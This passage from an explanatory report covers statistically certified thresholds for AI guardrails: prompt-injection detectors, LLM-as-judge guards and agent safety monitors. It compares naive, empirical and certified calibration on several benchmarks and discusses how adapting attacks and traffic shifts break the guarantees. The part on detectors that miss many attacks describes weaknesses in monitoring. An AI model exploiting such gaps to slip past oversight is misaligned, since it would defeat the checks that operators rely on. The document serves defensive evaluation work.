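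On new runs from the benchmark used for calibration, the guardrail raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 safe runs, which would mean one false alarm. So few runs would be far from enough to check a limit of a few percent.

In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, the guardrail lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless cases from 94% to 90%. But the paper lists α = 0.6 for this test. Under the rule as described, that would allow false alarms in up to 60% of safe runs, so the guarantee can't explain why the drop was so small.

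### Testing candidate thresholds

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a more general method that can limit other kinds of error, and its limits hold with a stated level of confidence instead of on average. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applied the method to models, including Jev, that return a score for a decision instead of writing text.

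The limit applies to the false-omission rate, the share of allowed inputs that are malicious. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds, ordered here from strictest to most permissive. For each candidate, the developer counts the inputs it would allow and the attacks among them, then calculates the probability of seeing that many attacks or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The candidate passes if this probability is at most 10%. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the most permissive candidate that passed. There is then at most a 10% chance that the chosen threshold's true false-omission rate exceeds the limit.

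Suppose the limit is 15% and a candidate threshold allows 100 inputs, ten of which are attacks. If the true rate were 15%, ten or fewer attacks would occur 9.9% of the time, so the candidate just passes. With 11 attacks, the candidate fails because 11 or fewer would occur 16% of the time, even though the observed rate of 11% is well below the limit.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold:

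- **Naive:** set the threshold equal to the limit, which would be safe if the scores were perfectly calibrated.
- **Empirical:** choose the threshold with the fewest false positives among those that meet the limit on the calibration data.
- **Certified:** use Learn-then-Test.

They tried six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered content moderation, agent safety, prompt injection and document filtering.

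| Rule | No usable threshold | Test error measurable | Limit exceeded on test data | Average excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 73 | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 |
| Certified | 129 | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 |

(The naive rule always gives a threshold, but in 32 settings it allowed no test inputs, so the false-omission rate was undefined.)

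The empirical rule often sets a threshold right at the limit, which helps explain why about half its results on new data are slightly above it. The certified rule leaves a margin. Its percentage also comes from easier cases, since it gave no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. When there is no threshold for a guardrail, Messoudi and Mansar's fallback is to block every input, a false-block rate of 100%.

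On the prompt-injection dataset, with a limit of 15%, certification had a cost but no visible benefit. Each cell gives the false-omission rate, then the share of legitimate inputs allowed:

| Model | Naive | Empirical | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11.2% / 86.1% | 13.9% / 95.4% | 10.2% / 79.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 27.0% / 94.3% | 13.2% / 71.4% | none |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.8% / 100% | 14.7% / 94.1% | 13.5% / 93.1% |
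| Kev, fine-tuned | 3.6% / 97.1% | 12.5% / 99.6% | 11.1% / 99.6% |

All the empirical thresholds on this dataset met the limit, including those for two models not in the table. Certification raised Jev's false-block rate from 4.6% to 21.0%, and no threshold for GPT-6-Luna could be certified. At a stricter limit of 5%, three of the five empirical thresholds exceeded the limit, by at most 1.3 percentage points. All four certified thresholds met it, but Jev's allowed only 29.9% of legitimate inputs, while fine-tuned Kev's allowed 97.0%. Kev is a small open model that Messoudi and Mansar had trained partly on examples from the same dataset. The share of legitimate inputs blocked under the same guarantee therefore depended almost entirely on how well the score separated them from attacks.

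The false-omission rate also depends on the base rate of attacks, which is 50% in this dataset. If only 1% of live inputs were attacks, a guardrail that allowed everything would have a false-omission rate of 1% and easily meet a 5% limit. A threshold certified on the balanced data would also meet the limit, but it would be much stricter than the limit requires and would block legitimate inputs as a result.

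### Guards that return only a verdict

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* instead limits the missed-attack rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate. It does this by choosing between system prompts for language models that answer only "block" or "allow".

The simpler of its two methods generates 20 candidate prompts from training data, then tests each one on separate labelled attacks and calculates an upper confidence bound on its missed-attack rate. A prompt passes if the bound is within the limit, and the developer picks the passing prompt that allows the most legitimate inputs. Any of the 20 candidates could pass by luck, so each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence to give 90% confidence overall.

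This makes the test strict when attacks are scarce. The Deepset dataset has 149 attacks for certification, so to pass a 10% limit, a prompt can miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. With BIPIA's 903 attacks, it can miss about 7%.

The second method rewrites prompts over 20 rounds, using mistakes on the training data and restricted feedback from the certification data. On BIPIA, the two methods gave these missed-attack rates and shares of legitimate inputs allowed:

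| Limit on missed attacks | Guard model | Fixed set of 20 prompts | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o-mini | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| 10% | GPT-5.4-mini | none | 1% / 78% |
| 20% | GPT-4o-mini | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| 20% | GPT-5.4-mini | none | 14% / 85% |
| 30% | GPT-4o-mini | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| 30% | GPT-5.4-mini | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |

Every prompt met its limit on the test data. A further check with GPT-4o-mini repeated the rewriting method on 50 random splits of BIPIA. All 49 prompts certified at a 20% limit met it, as did all 50 at a 30% limit. Average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, well below the limits.

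The false-block rates were high, however, between 11% and 42%. The original prompt for GPT-5.4-mini blocked 7% of legitimate inputs but missed 38% of attacks. False-block rates were lower on Deepset, from 0% to 17%. With GPT-4o-mini at a 10% limit, the rewritten prompt blocked 42% of legitimate BIPIA inputs, while a prompt in the fixed set also passed and blocked only 16%. The certificate covers only missed attacks, so a developer could not have learned from it that a better prompt existed.

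A developer could also require each candidate to meet a limit on false blocks. The paper leaves that for future work, and none of its certified prompts would have come close to meeting a 1% limit on BIPIA.

### When the traffic changes

A limit on missed attacks can fail when attackers adapt, because the attacks used to certify it no longer represent those the guardrail faces. New attacks don't break a limit on false blocks, but they can still make the guardrail much less useful. In *Confidently Wrong*, detectors with fixed thresholds missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

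The limit on false blocks no longer holds when legitimate traffic changes. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new traffic differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the average false-block rate is at most α + ε, where α is the original limit. For example, if a new document source supplies 5% of legitimate calls and the rest stay the same, a 1% limit could become 6%.

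The damage can be much larger when the guardrail moves to a different application. DreamGuard's developers calibrated its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and applied them unchanged to three others:

| Benchmark | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 29.4% |

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found the same weakness in a different setting, where language models extract structured data and abstain when uncertain. A fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. The paper recommends checking again that the limit holds after the data shifts.

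The operator can maintain a limit on false blocks by collecting new legitimate calls and recalculating the threshold. This is easier than maintaining a limit on missed attacks because legitimate calls are plentiful. But the new sample has to include legitimate calls that the guardrail blocked. If it contains only allowed calls, every score is at or below the old threshold, so the new threshold will usually be lower. With a 1% limit, each recalibration would then block about another 1% of the remaining legitimate calls. After ten rounds, the guardrail would block about 10% of legitimate calls, even though each calibration set would appear to meet the limit.
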